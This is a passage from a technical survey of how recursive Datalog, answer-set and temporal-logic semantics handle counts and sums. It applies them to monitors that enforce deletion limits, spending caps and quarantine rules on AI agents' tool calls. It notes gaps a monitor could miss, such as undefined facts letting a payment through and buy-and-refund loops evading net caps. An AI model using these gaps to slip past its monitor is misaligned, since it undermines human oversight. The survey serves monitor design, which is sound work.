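| sum | non-negative numbers | larger |
| max | numbers | larger |
| min | numbers | smaller |

The restriction on sums matters for spending rules because if a log records a refund as a payment of −1,000, a new fact can lower the total and the guarantee no longer holds. An average also lacks the guarantee, since one small payment can lower it, unless the number of values in the group is fixed.

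In *Fixpoint Semantics and Optimization of Recursive Datalog Programs with Aggregates* (2017), Zaniolo, Yang and colleagues say this approach covers all four aggregates but object that it needs different lattices for different aggregates. This is a problem when a loop feeds a minimum into a sum, because the minimum improves by falling while the sum has to rise.

The control program can avoid the lattice if its last two rules become one, under which X controls Y if the sum exceeds 50. The total then never appears as a fact that has to change. Ross and Sagiv point out that the merged program fits a narrower class that Mumick and colleagues described in 1990, in which new facts may only add facts to the head. A shortest-path program can't avoid the lattice this way because its later steps need the computed length itself.

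### "At least" and "at most"

The comparison `N > 50` passes the test because a total that has gone over 50 stays over 50 as more shares come in. The quarantine rule also passes, because once two quarantined agents have fed `buyer`, a third can't bring the count below two.

Ross and Sagiv illustrate such a count with a party where each guest comes only if at least K people they know are coming. K can differ from guest to guest. A higher K makes the condition harder to meet, but K is a given fact that the recursion never changes, so the rule still passes. A policy can therefore store a different quarantine threshold for each agent.

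"At most" fails because a conclusion drawn from it can lose its support. In the sample run, "at most three deletion attempts" turns false at c7, when a rule inside the recursion may already have used it. "Exactly k" fails too, because it includes "at most k". Ross and Sagiv illustrate this with a program in which `p(b)` and `q(b)` are given. `p(a)` holds if there is exactly one q, and `q(a)` holds if there is exactly one p. Adding `p(a)` makes two p facts, which blocks `q(a)`, and adding `q(a)` blocks `p(a)` in the same way. Both results are minimal, and nothing in the rules favours one over the other.

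A rule for exceeding a tool-call limit is therefore easier to place in a recursion than a rule for staying within it. "Deny if the total is over 2,500" has the safe form, unlike "allow if the total is at most 2,500". Rewriting a permission as a denial isn't always enough, though. The self-referring quota counts allowed calls, so if "allowed" means "not denied", every new denial lowers the count that led to it.

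The least fixpoint also determines the result when agents could be quarantined only because of each other. If the data flow is the same as before but the scanner has flagged only `reader`, then `buyer` and `main` each have one source that is certainly quarantined. If both were quarantined, each would have two, which would satisfy the rule. The rule is also satisfied if neither is quarantined, and in the least fixpoint, neither is. Ross and Sagiv make the same choice in their party example, where a group of friends can't agree to come based on each other's promises.

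### Leaving facts undefined

Programs outside the monotonic class need a different semantics. One option is the *well-founded semantics*, first developed for negation, which makes each fact true, false or undefined. Kemp and Stuckey (1991) extended it to aggregates in *Semantics of Logic Programs with Aggregates*. According to Ross and Sagiv, Kemp and Stuckey's version lets a rule use an aggregate only when every fact it might count is known to be true or false.

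This condition is cautious, and it leaves much undefined when the data contain loops. If `searcher` and `reader` are both flagged, `buyer` has two quarantined sources whatever happens to `main`. But the count might also include `main`, whose status depends on `buyer`, so `buyer` and `main` both stay undefined. Ross and Sagiv find that this semantics leaves too much undefined to be interesting for companies with loops in their shareholdings.

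Van Gelder's *The Well-Founded Semantics of Aggregation* (1992) offers a version that leaves fewer facts undefined. It still differs from Ross and Sagiv's semantics when facts support each other in a circle. In an example Ross and Sagiv adapt from Van Gelder, A owns 30% of B and 30% of C, while B and C each own 60% of the other. If A controlled B, it would have 90% of C, and C's shares would then give it 90% of B. Nothing else supports A's control of either company. Under Ross and Sagiv's semantics, A controls neither company, while Van Gelder's leaves both cases undefined.

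### Guessing an answer and checking it

Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, handled negation differently. Their method starts with a guess at the complete set of facts and uses it to evaluate every negated condition. It deletes each rule that has a failed negated condition, then removes the negated conditions from the remaining rules. The resulting program has no negation, so it has a least set of consequences. If that set equals the guess, the guess is a *stable model*, or *answer set*. A program can have one answer set, several or none, and *answer set programming* (ASP) uses solvers to search for them.

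The proposals for aggregates differ in how they treat a count when checking a guess. Kemp and Stuckey also defined a stable version, which treats a count like a negation. If the guess makes the count condition true, they delete the condition and keep the rest of the rule. This lets a guess support itself. In the case with only `reader` flagged, a guess that puts `buyer` and `main` in quarantine makes both counts equal to two. With the conditions deleted, the rules derive both agents, so the guess passes. The guess that leaves both out of quarantine also passes, so there are two answer sets.

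Faber, Pfeifer and Leone (2011) delete the rules whose bodies are false under the guess and keep the other rules intact, including their counts. As Gelfond and Zhang summarize it in *Vicious Circle Principle and Logic Programs with Aggregates* (2018), the guess must then be a minimal set that satisfies the remaining rules. This rules out the self-supporting quarantine, because the smaller set with only `reader` in quarantine also satisfies those rules. Ferraris (2011) covers a broader language with nested formulas. The survey *Aggregate Semantics for Propositional Answer Set Programs* (2021) explains that the two approaches can give different answers when "not" precedes an aggregate or an atom that the aggregate counts. The quarantine rules contain no "not", so the two approaches agree here.

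*Well-founded and Stable Semantics of Logic Programs with Aggregates*, by Pelov, Denecker and Bruynooghe, uses three truth values even when computing stable models. Its operator derives what is certain from partly known facts, and the results depend on how precisely it approximates each aggregate. In the most precise version, a condition is true if it holds however the open facts turn out. This makes more conditions true than Kemp and Stuckey's well-founded rule does. With `searcher` and `reader` flagged, `buyer` has at least two quarantined sources in every case, so the operator can derive at once that `buyer` is quarantined, and then that `main` is too.

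Gelfond and Zhang (2014) make the strictest proposal, in the conference version of the Vicious Circle paper. They think earlier proposals often lack clear intuitive principles, and they start from one that they trace to Poincaré: a definition may not refer to a totality that includes the thing defined. If the guess makes a count true, they replace the count with the complete list of facts that it counted. The rule can then fire only after other rules have derived everything on the list.

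### One rule that looks empty

A count can't be negative, so the condition in this one-rule program seems to add nothing:

```
p(a) :- count{X : p(X)} >= 0.
```

Ross and Sagiv's semantics derives `p(a)`. The count is 0 in the first round, which satisfies the rule's condition, and the condition still holds when the count rises to 1. Ross and Sagiv also have a second kind of aggregate that ignores empty groups, as grouping in SQL does. With that kind, the rule never fires and the least fixpoint is empty.

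Under Kemp and Stuckey's well-founded semantics, `p(a)` is undefined because the rule cannot be applied until `p(a)` is known, even though its condition holds either way. Their stable semantics accepts `p(a)`, since the condition is true under any guess and is removed from the rule. Faber and colleagues' semantics also accepts it, because the only smaller set is the empty set, which does not satisfy the rule. Ferraris's semantics gives the same result. The precise version of Pelov and colleagues' operator derives `p(a)` because the condition holds whether the count is 0 or 1. Van Gelder's semantics probably makes it true as well, since Ross and Sagiv say that his translation of monotonic programs often gives the same true facts as their semantics.

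Under Gelfond and Zhang's definition, there is no answer set. If the guess is empty, the list of counted facts is empty, so the rule derives `p(a)` and contradicts the guess. If the guess is `p(a)`, the list consists of `p(a)`, and the rule becomes "`p(a)` if `p(a)`", which derives nothing. Their paper discusses a similar program that also has no answer set, in which `p(a)` is given and `p(b)` holds if the count is above 0. They admit that a reasonable person could believe both facts, since `p(a)` alone satisfies the condition. They fix this by leaving b out of the count, as in the quota that counted only *other* deletions.

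Excluding the agent itself doesn't help in the quarantine case, because `buyer` isn't among its own sources. With both scanners' flags in place, the rule for `buyer` under the full guess becomes one that requires `searcher`, `reader` and `main`, while the rule for `main` requires `reader` and `buyer`. `buyer` and `main` therefore depend on each other, and neither can be derived. The smaller guesses fail too, so the program has no answer set.

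| Semantics | The rule "at least 0" | `searcher` and `reader` flagged: `buyer` and `main` | Only `reader` flagged: `buyer` and `main` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Sagiv | `p(a)` | quarantined | free |
| Kemp and Stuckey, well-founded | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Kemp and Stuckey, stable | `p(a)` | quarantined | two answers |
| Faber and colleagues; Ferraris | `p(a)` | quarantined | free |
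| Pelov and colleagues, most precise | `p(a)` | quarantined | free |
| Gelfond and Zhang | no answer | no answer | free |

Faber's and Pelov's rows match here, but they differ on conditions such as "not equal to 1". Gelfond and Zhang discuss a program, adapted from Son and Pontelli (2007), in which `p(0)` and `p(1)` imply each other and `p(1)` also holds if the number of p facts isn't 1. Faber and colleagues accept the set with both facts, because no smaller set satisfies the rules. Son and Pontelli and Pelov's precise operator reject it. The condition holds for zero facts and for two but fails for one, so it isn't certain while the two facts are undecided.

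Such a condition isn't *convex*. A condition is convex if, whenever it holds for a smaller set and a larger one, it also holds for every set in between. "At least k", "at most k" and "exactly k" are all convex. *Aggregate Semantics for Propositional Answer Set Programs* reports that most of the semantics agree on stratified programs and that many agree on programs with convex aggregates. The quarantine rule's condition is convex, but Gelfond and Zhang's answer differs from Faber's.

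### The same policy under two semantics

Suppose a policy also says that a quarantined agent may not pay anyone, and `buyer` requests payment c3 after the scanner has flagged both agents. With the same policy text, Ross and Sagiv's semantics derives the denial, but Kemp and Stuckey's well-founded semantics leaves it undefined. A monitor like FORGE that ignored undefined facts would find no denial and could let the payment through. Under Gelfond and Zhang's semantics, the entire program has no answer, so the monitor also loses the verdicts of unrelated rules.

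If only `reader` has a flag, Kemp and Stuckey's stable models give two answer sets, so a monitor using this semantics could allow or refuse the payment depending on which one its solver finds first. Refusing whenever any answer set contains a denial is safer, but the monitor then has to consider all of them.

The 2021 survey notes that most of the proposed semantics have never been supported by any system. For recursive rules with non-convex aggregates, it names only the solver clingo, which uses the approach of Ferraris and of Faber and colleagues. Condie and colleagues consider answer-set methods better suited to problems that are hard anyway, because these methods need more computation than a least fixpoint. A least fixpoint is therefore usually the better choice for a monitor that has to decide before every tool call.

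The disagreement can also be useful. When a result is undefined, the rules don't settle the question, and a monitor could send the case to a person. An author could also test a policy under two semantics before deployment. If the results differed, they would point to a loop whose meaning the author should decide.

The author can sometimes write that decision into the rules. The quarantine rule treats an agent as clean until enough evidence arrives. To presume the opposite, the author can instead define an agent as `cleared` if the scanner hasn't flagged it and all but at most one of its sources are cleared. The number of sources is given, so "all but at most one" means "at least the number of sources minus one", and the rule has the safe form.

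With both flags in place, the new rule clears neither `buyer` nor `main`, as the old rule did. With only `reader` flagged, `main` can be cleared only if `buyer` is, and `buyer` only if `main` is, so the least fixpoint clears neither, whereas the old rule left both free. The new rule is probably better for a policy that guards payments, though two harmless agents that exchange data could block each other until someone intervenes.

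## Counts and sums that only grow (2010 to 2024)

Ross and Sagiv made recursive totals work by changing the order on sets of facts, so that `held(a, c, 55)` could replace `held(a, c, 30)`. One can also keep both facts and read them as lower bounds, meaning that A holds at least 30% and at least 55% of C. A rising total then only adds facts, as in plain Datalog, so the usual order on sets is enough.

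Mazuran, Serra and Zaniolo (2013) extended Datalog in this way in *A declarative extension of horn clauses, and its significance for datalog*, and called the result Datalog<sup>FS</sup>, for "frequency support". A Datalog<sup>FS</sup> rule can require a condition to hold in at least a given number of different ways. *Extending the power of datalog recursion*, by the same three researchers, describes this as reasoning about the number of distinct variable assignments that satisfy a condition. The earlier rule for detecting a fourth deletion encoded this kind of count explicitly, with four atoms and six inequalities, but only for one fixed number.

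### Every number up to the count

Zaniolo and colleagues write the monotonic count as `mcount`. It returns every whole number from 1 up to the size of the set, whereas an ordinary count returns only the size. A deletion limit looks like this:

```
attempts(P, N) :- by(C, P), deleted(C), mcount((P), (C), N).
over(P) :- limit(P, L), attempts(P, N), N > L.
```

In `mcount`, P is the variable to group by, C is what to count, and N is the result. If `main` makes all the calls of the sample run and has a limit of 3, the answers are:

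| After call | Ordinary count | `mcount` | `over(main)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| c4 | 2 | 1, 2 | no |
| c5 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | no |
| c7 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | yes |

`mcount` keeps its earlier numbers when it adds a new one, whereas an ordinary count replaces them. The violation appears once `mcount` produces the number 4, and no later call can remove it. The limit is now a fact, so each agent can have its own, which the handwritten rule didn't allow.

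The fact `attempts(main, 3)` becomes true at c5 and stays true after c7, so it means "at least 3", not "exactly 3". To express "exactly 3", a rule needs `attempts(P, 3), not attempts(P, 4)`, which is true after c5 and false after c7. Someone who writes `N = 3` with `mcount` to mean "exactly 3" gets "at least 3" instead, with no error message. "At most 3" is `not attempts(P, 4)`, which can also turn false. Both conditions are safe in a layer above the count, but not in a recursion that feeds it.

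Ordinary rules can define `mcount` if the language has lists. Zaniolo, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Monotonic Properties of Completed Aggregates in Recursive Queries*, give a definition that comes to this:

```
upto(1, [X]) :- p(X).
upto(N+1, [X|L]) :- upto(N, L), p(X), new(X, L).
```

`[X|L]` means the list L with X added at the front, and `new(X, L)` means that X differs from everything in L. These rules don't need the calls to be ordered because they build lists in every possible order. For the four deletion attempts they build 64 lists to derive four numbers, and for ten attempts they would build nearly ten million. A real engine visits each item once, in whatever order it stores them. The lists are needed only to prove that `mcount` has a least fixpoint, as any set of positive rules does.

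This guarantee allows the count inside a recursion, as in the quarantine policy:

```
quarantined(Y) :- flagged(Y).
quarantined(Y) :- sources(Y, N), N >= 2.
sources(Y, N) :- quarantined(X), fed(X, Y), mcount((Y), (X), N).
```

When `searcher` and `reader` are flagged, the rules quarantine `buyer` and then `main`, as before. Quarantining `main` adds `sources(buyer, 3)` but leaves `sources(buyer, 2)` in place, so the reason for quarantining `buyer` still holds.

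*Graph Queries in a Next-Generation Datalog System*, by Shkapsky, Zeng and Zaniolo, describes DeAL, a UCLA engine that offers this count as `fscnt`. One of the paper's programs counts the paths between two points in a network, which Datalog with stratified aggregates can't express. Checking a limit over a whole run of a trace rarely requires that much expressiveness.

### Payments and refunds

The monotonic sum, `msum`, adds amounts by splitting them into units and counting the units. Payment c1, for example, becomes 1,000 items, (c1, 1) to (c1, 1000). Because each item includes the call identifier, the equal payments c1 and c6 stay separate. After c3, the sum returns every whole number from 1 to 2,000. Payment c6 adds the numbers from 2,001 to 3,000, including 2,501, so c6 breaks a limit of 2,500.

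Amounts have to be positive. A refund of 500, recorded as −500, has no units to count, and the definition of Zaniolo and colleagues produces units only for amounts above zero. Suppose an agent makes two payments of 1,000, receives a refund of 500 and then pays 900:

| Entry | Net total | Gross total |
|---|---|---|
| pays 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| pays 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| receives 500 back | 1,500 | 2,000 |
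| pays 900 | 2,400 | 2,900 |

Under a cap of 2,500, the net total is within the limit and the gross total is over it. Taken literally, `msum` computes the gross total. An engine that adds the recorded amounts computes the net total, but that total can fall, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the refund arrived after the payment of 900, the net total would reach 2,900 and then drop to 2,400. The engine would derive a violation and later have to withdraw it and everything derived from it.

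In the 2017 design of Zaniolo and colleagues, the compiler checks that the amounts are positive. The rule writer can guarantee this by adding a condition such as `X > 0` to the rule. Without it, the compiler prints a warning, but the rule writer can still run the program under a "trust-but-verify" policy, which reports any negative amount as an error at run time. In a spending rule, the added condition drops every refund from the sum, so a rule writer who adds it only to silence the warning also changes a cap on net spending into a cap on gross spending.

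A cap on gross spending is the easiest kind to enforce, since it works anywhere in the rules, including inside a recursion. It is also strict, because an agent that returns a faulty purchase can't spend the refunded money.

A cap on net spending must either be in a layer above the payments or use the step-numbered running total from the earlier quota program. With step numbers, the total after each call is a separate fact, so the total of 2,000 after the second entry stays true when a refund lowers the total to 1,500 after the third. But a net cap doesn't limit turnover. An agent that kept buying something for 1,000 and returning it for a full refund would never exceed the 2,500 cap, however many fees it ran up elsewhere.

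Keeping separate growing sums for payments and refunds lets an author cap both the net and gross amounts, for instance at 2,500 and 10,000. The difficulty remains, because the net amount can still fall. Where refunds are common, using both caps is probably best, since the net cap limits the money outstanding and the gross cap eventually stops a loop. Where refunds are rare, the gross cap alone is simpler and errs on the side of refusing.

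### Keeping only the best value

For a total of 3,000, `msum` derives 3,000 facts, or 300,000 if the log records amounts in cents. Zaniolo and colleagues conclude that `msum` shouldn't be part of the language people write in. Rule authors should write an ordinary `sum`, and the compiler should treat it as `msum` followed by `max`. An engine can then store only the largest number, as long as dropping the smaller ones during the recursion doesn't change the result.

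Their test for this is called *pre-mappability*. Let $T(I)$ be what one round of the recursive rules yields from a set of facts $I$, and let $\gamma$ be the operation that keeps only the smallest, or only the largest, value in each group. Then $\gamma$ is pre-mappable to the rules if, for every $I$,

$$\gamma(T(I)) = \gamma(T(\gamma(I))).$$

In words, dropping values before a round as well as after it must give the same result as dropping them only after it. Take an agent looking for the cheapest way to send money through several accounts, each transfer having a fee:

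```
cost(Y, F) :- fee(main, Y, F).
cost(Y, F+G) :- cost(X, F), fee(X, Y, G).
```

Suppose one route to account C costs 5 and another costs 2, and a transfer from C to B costs 1. The recursive rule gives routes to B that cost 6 and 3, so the minimum is 3. If the engine drops the 5 before applying the rule, the minimum is still 3. A minimum or maximum passes the test if a higher cost in the body of a rule never leads to a lower cost in the head.

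Dropping values early also solves the problem of loops that produce ever longer routes. With the minimum inside the recursion, the engine discards each detour immediately, so evaluation ends. Zaniolo and colleagues prove that, under pre-mappability, the remaining values are a minimal fixpoint of the new rules and match what the original program would have kept.

A cap can break the property for a maximum. Suppose an author wants the most expensive route with total fees below 10. Two routes to C cost 5 and 8, and the next transfer costs 3. The transfer brings the first route's total to 8, which is allowed, and the second's to 11, which isn't. If the engine keeps only the 8 at C, it finds no route beyond C. The minimum would still be correct here, since the cheaper route is also more likely to stay under the cap.

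A test such as "spent more than 2,500" causes no such trouble. If any of the numbers that `msum` derives is above 2,500, the largest one is too, so the engine can keep the largest and discard the rest. Pre-mappability therefore lets a monitor enforce an upper limit with a single stored number per group, although it doesn't make any new upper limit expressible.

When the compiler can't prove the property, Zaniolo and colleagues would let the user run the program anyway, test it in a debugging mode and then switch the checks off. That may be reasonable for data analysis, but it is a weak basis for a security policy because an attacker may produce traces unlike any in the tests. Ordinary stratification depends only on the rules, so it avoids this problem.

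### How much time it saves

Zaniolo and colleagues measured the effect in DeALS, the system around DeAL, with four programs for the shortest paths from one starting point. The first computed all path lengths and then took the minimum, as stratification requires. The second took the minimum inside the recursion. The third used XY-stratification, with step numbers, and the fourth used a monotonic minimum. The test machine had 256 GB of memory, and the engine ran on one processor core.

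The artificial networks had no loops, and each possible forward link was present with probability 0.1. The four real networks came from a Stanford collection and ranged from 282,000 points and 2.3 million links to 4.8 million points and 69 million links. Links in both kinds of network had random lengths from 1 to 100. For every network, the researchers chose five starting points at random and averaged five runs from each.

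| Program | Artificial networks without loops | Real networks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum after the recursion | 7 to 177 times slower than the next slowest | did not finish |
| XY-stratified | about 2 times slower than the minimum in the recursion | about 3 times slower |
| Minimum in the recursion | among the fastest | among the fastest |
| Monotonic minimum | about the same | about the same |

The stratified program failed on the real networks because those networks contain loops. The remaining programs perform much more alike, and the XY-stratified one does worse mainly because its execution plan is more complicated.

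These figures come from the designers' own system, and every baseline ran on that system too. They also cover only minima, so they give no direct evidence about counts or sums. *Big Data Analytics with Datalog Queries on Spark*, by Shkapsky, Yang and colleagues, presents a second system, BigDatalog, which runs Datalog on the cluster platform Apache Spark. Zaniolo and colleagues report that BigDatalog outperformed graph programs written in GraphX, Spark's graph library.

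The time saved is likely to be small for a limit on a trace. A running total takes one addition per call, and even the 15,000 calls in Mandiant's case study are few by database standards. The time saved matters more if the policy also follows data or money through a large network with loops.

### Sums over a known number of items

A monotonic sum provides every partial total, but a rule sometimes needs the final one. In their 2019 paper, Zaniolo and colleagues divide an aggregate into two phases. The *continuous* phase, which is monotonic, adds one item at a time and reports the total so far. The *final* phase returns a value when no items remain. It usually isn't monotonic, because detecting the end requires a negation, namely that there is no further item.

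If the number of items is known in advance, the negation is unnecessary. The program adds up the items, counting them as it goes, and outputs the sum when the count reaches the known number. No later item can change that sum, so this *completed* aggregate is safe to use in recursion.

The example follows the population of a group of cities. Each city starts with 100,000 people, and the data give the fraction that moves from each city to each other city in a year. A city's population next year is the sum of the people who stay and the people who arrive. The recursion runs from year to year, but each sum has the same number of terms every year, so the program could count them before the recursion starts. In practice, the engine instead detects when it has processed the last term.

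Serial numbers put a trace into the same form. Exactly K−1 calls come before call K, and each contributes 1 if it was a deletion the monitor allowed and 0 otherwise. At c7 the six contributions are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Once the program has added all six, the total of 3 is final, and the rules can safely use it to refuse a fourth deletion. So completed aggregates help with an upper limit, and they can handle "fewer than three allowed so far", which `mcount` can't.

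They depend on a complete log. If the entry for c3 went missing, the count would stop at five and the final total for c7 would never appear. A rule that allows a deletion only when it has a final total would then refuse c7, but a rule that denies only when it has a final total would let it through. Permission is therefore the safer form here, although denial was safer with `mcount`. The method also doesn't apply when the number of items isn't known, as when sub-agents report payments whenever they choose.

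### Merging records from several machines

Bloom is a rule language for programs spread over several machines. Its lattice version lets rules handle values other than sets, as long as the values can be merged in a way that doesn't depend on order or repetition. Sets merge by union, numbers can merge by taking the larger, and truth values can merge by "or". The rules then apply monotone functions from one kind of value to another. For example, a set's size can only increase as the set grows, so the test "more than 3" on that size can only change from false to true.

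Suppose one machine recorded deletion attempts c2 and c4, and another recorded c4, c5 and c7. The union of these sets has four members, so the test for more than 3 becomes true. If the machines had exchanged only counts, taking the larger of 2 and 3 would miss the violation, and adding them would give 5 because c4 would be counted twice. For a spending limit, the machines have to merge sets of call identifiers with their amounts, which must be positive.

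This helps to detect a breach in a trace that arrives late, out of order or in several copies, but it doesn't prevent the breach. Before the two machines exchange records, the first has records of only two attempts and could still allow another, although the limit of three is already broken. The condition "there is still room under the limit" isn't monotone, so a machine has to coordinate with the others before relying on it.

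### Sums over derivations

Plain Datalog combines the conditions of a rule with "and" and alternative derivations with "or". Abo Khamis and colleagues replace these with other pairs of operations. The values and their operations form a *semiring*, which roughly means that they obey the usual laws of arithmetic but need not allow subtraction. With addition in place of "and" and the minimum in place of "or", the rules for `cost` compute the lowest-cost routes. With multiplication in place of "and" and addition in place of "or", a program sums a value over all derivations.

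The choice of semiring determines whether a loop can stop. Suppose a value $x$ depends on itself. With minimum and addition, a typical equation is $x = \min(0, x+1)$, which reaches its solution, 0, after one round. With ordinary addition over the natural numbers, the equation becomes $x = 1 + x$, which has no finite solution, so the rounds produce 1, 2, 3 and so on. Abo Khamis and colleagues show that if adding any value to the semiring's "true" leaves "true" unchanged, evaluation stops within as many rounds as there are possible derived facts. Minimum over non-negative numbers has this property, but ordinary addition doesn't.

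Their theory is more useful for deciding whether the computation of a recursive total will finish than for enforcing a limit on that total. If an agent is under `main` by two routes, summing over derivations again counts its payments twice in the shared budget. To avoid this, the rule writer has to reduce the family relation to true-or-false facts before adding the payments, so that the recursion no longer contains a sum.

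### Saying what the rules leave open

Liu and Stoller trace the conflicting semantics to unstated assumptions and ask the rule author to declare them. In one of their examples, Tom will attend a seminar if at least 20 people attend. With 19 others attending, the condition holds if Tom attends and fails if he doesn't. The quarantine policy is circular in the same way when only `reader` has a flag, because `buyer` and `main` would each be quarantined only if the other were.

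The author declares each relation *certain* or *uncertain*. A certain relation contains what the rules derive and nothing else. In an uncertain relation, facts can also be undefined. It can be *complete*, meaning that the program contains every rule for it, and a complete relation can be *closed*, which makes a fact false if deriving it would require assuming it. The declarations give these results:

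| Declaration of `quarantined` | `buyer` and `main` |
|---|---|
| certain | free |
| uncertain, complete and closed | free |
| uncertain, complete, not closed | undefined |
| uncertain, not complete | undefined |

In the third case, Liu and Stoller's *constraint semantics* also lists the consistent ways to settle the undefined facts: both agents are in quarantine or neither is. If the relation isn't complete, even an agent with no suspicious source stays undefined unless it has a flag or enough quarantined sources. An incomplete relation would suit a scanner that finds some bad agents but can't clear the rest.

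Their treatment of partly known totals is especially relevant to limits. As in the most precise version of Pelov and colleagues' semantics, a comparison follows if it holds however the undefined facts turn out. Checking every combination can take exponential time, so they also give rules that take linear time:

| Comparison | Follows if |
|---|---|
| count > k | the true facts alone number more than k |
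| count = k | the true facts number k and none is undefined |
| count < k | the true and undefined facts together number less than k |
| sum > k | the true amounts plus any undefined negative amounts exceed k |

Suppose a policy allows at most three deletions of protected files. Deletions c2, c4 and c5 certainly count, but the rules leave open whether c7 does. Then neither "more than 3" nor "less than 4" follows, and a monitor could ask a person to decide. If c7 certainly counted too, "more than 3" would follow no matter how many other cases were open.

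The refund example works similarly. If the payments total 2,900 and the rules leave open whether a refund of 500 is genuine, the sum is either 2,900 or 2,400, so "over 2,500" doesn't follow. If the doubtful refund were only 300, the sum would be at least 2,600, so the violation would follow.

The linear-time rules can miss conclusions. If two deletions depend on the same undecided condition, the count is either 0 or 2. The exact method derives that the count is not 1, but the linear-time rules leave this undecided. Liu and Stoller say that the linear-time rules gave the precise answer on every example they studied from the literature.

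A rule author can use a count with "more than" or "at least" in a recursive relation without declaring the relation uncertain. A sum requires that declaration by default, but Liu and Stoller allow an exception if the amounts are known to be positive, a condition `msum` also requires. Their rules don't solve the self-referring quota. Given two requests and a quota of one, they leave both requests undefined. This semantics helps a monitor separate certain breaches from possible ones, but a quota still requires an order for deciding requests.

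### When an answer is computable at all

Positive Datalog with integer arithmetic is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a given fact follows. This doesn't affect a simple running total over a finite list of calls, but no compiler can guarantee an answer for every recursive rule with sums.

*Limit Datalog* restricts the language to recover decidability. Each numeric relation keeps either a largest or a smallest value. If `spent` keeps the largest and `spent(main, 2000)` holds, then `spent(main, N)` holds for every smaller N. This builds the idea behind `mcount` into the relation. The rules also may not multiply two numbers that both come from the recursion.

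Under these restrictions, deciding whether a fact follows is coNExpTime-complete in combined complexity, where both the rules and the data can vary. In data complexity, where the rules are fixed and only the data grow, it is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely even for a fixed policy. A further condition called *stability* reduces these bounds to ExpTime and PTime. Roughly, it lets the evaluator recognise when a loop would raise a value forever, and set that value to infinity instead. If a faulty log linked the calls in a loop, a stable program could conclude that the total exceeds the cap, whereas computing the earlier running total would never finish.

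The PTime bound is the important one for a monitor that checks a fixed policy against a growing trace. It guarantees that evaluation terminates, but polynomial-time evaluation can still be too slow to run before every call.

The author also has to choose the right kind of limit. If `spent` keeps the largest value, "more than 2,500" works. But "at most 2,500" is true even after a total of 3,000, because the relation also contains every smaller number. A relation that keeps the smallest value behaves the opposite way. After a total of 3,000, it contains 3,000 and every larger number, so "at most 2,500" is false. With step numbers, both relations can record the same total after each call, and a policy can use one to deny payments and the other to permit them.

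## Counting over time windows in runtime monitoring (2013 to 2025)

A Datalog program can limit a total over "any 5 minutes", but its author has to write the code that stores a timestamp with every call and compares it with the current time. Palumbo and colleagues list this as a gap in FORGE and suggest adding temporal operators so that authors could write rate limits without this bookkeeping.

Such operators come from runtime verification. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes its two main activities as creating a monitor from a specification and using it to evaluate the trace of a running system. The result covers only the observed run, but the method also works for a system that nobody can analyse in advance, such as an agent.

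Some tools check a log only after the system has stopped, which Boufaied, Bianculli and Briand call offline trace checking in *A Model-driven Approach to Trace Checking of Temporal Properties with Aggregations*. Offline checking can show an auditor that an agent overspent, but stopping the next payment requires an online monitor, which processes each event as it arrives.

### Temporal formulas with counts and sums

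Many of these monitors use metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). In this logic, a log is a sequence of time points, each with a timestamp and a finite set of events such as `delete(c2, f1)`. The monitor evaluates a formula at every time point. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "for all", formulas can contain operators that refer to the past:

- $\text{ONCE}_I\ \psi$ holds if $\psi$ held at some time point whose age lies in the interval $I$.
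- $\varphi\ \text{SINCE}_I\ \psi$ holds if $\psi$ held at such a time point and $\varphi$ has held at every time point after it.

Without an interval, both operators reach back to the start of the log. ONCE by itself can express "someone approved this file in the last hour", but it returns only true or false, not a total.

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added aggregates to MFOTL, in work they first presented in 2013. Their new formula has the form

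$$[\omega_t\ \bar z.\ \psi](y;\ \bar g).$$

The formula $\psi$ selects the data, and $\omega$ is a function such as CNT, SUM, MIN, MAX or AVG. The term $t$ is the value to aggregate, $\bar g$ lists the variables to group by, and $\bar z$ lists all other variables of $\psi$. The result $y$ is $\omega(M)$, where $M$ is the multiset

$$M = \{\!\{\, t(\bar d) \mid \psi \text{ holds for } \bar z = \bar d \,\}\!\}.$$

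For the payments up to c6, grouped by recipient, $M$ is $\{\!\{1000, 1000\}\!\}$ for A and $\{\!\{1000\}\!\}$ for B.

A group with no data has no result, as in Krötzsch's definition for Datalog. But if the formula doesn't group, CNT and SUM return 0 for an empty log, so "fewer than three deletions so far" holds before the first deletion without an extra rule. Counting deletions separately for each agent still requires an extra rule for agents that haven't deleted anything.

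### The sample limits as formulas

Let `delete(c, f)` mean that call c tries to delete file f, and let `pay(c, r, a)` mean that call c pays the amount a to r. The two limits over the whole run are:

$$\text{ALWAYS}\ \forall n.\ [\mathrm{CNT}_c\ c, f.\ \text{ONCE}\ \mathrm{delete}(c,f)](n) \rightarrow n \le 3$$

$$\text{ALWAYS}\ \forall s.\ [\mathrm{SUM}_a\ a, c, r.\ \text{ONCE}\ \mathrm{pay}(c,r,a)](s) \rightarrow s \le 2500$$

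For the 5-minute versions, $\text{ONCE}_{[0,6)}$ replaces ONCE. Timestamps in this logic are whole numbers and the interval excludes its right end, so $[0,6)$ covers calls that are 0 to 5 minutes old. The monitor computes these values:

| Total | At c6 | At c7 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion attempts, whole run | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Deletion attempts, 5 minutes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Payments, whole run | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
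| Payments, 5 minutes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

The whole-run spending limit fails at c6 and again at c7, although c7 is not a payment, because the monitor evaluates the formula at every time point. If a program blocked every call for which the formula was false, one excessive payment would also block all later calls unrelated to money. The rule's author can avoid this by adding a condition that the current call is a payment.

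The call identifier c keeps equal payments apart, as in Datalog. Basin and colleagues give an example without an identifier, in which Bob withdraws 9 and 3 on day 5 and another 3 on day 8. The total on day 8 comes out as 12 instead of 15, because "Bob withdrew 3 within the last 31 days" can only be true once, even though he did it twice. They considered a logic that counts how many times a formula holds, but found it hard to define, especially for negation. If both sides of an "or" hold, the combined count could be the larger of the two counts or their sum, and depending on the choice, some standard laws of logic fail.

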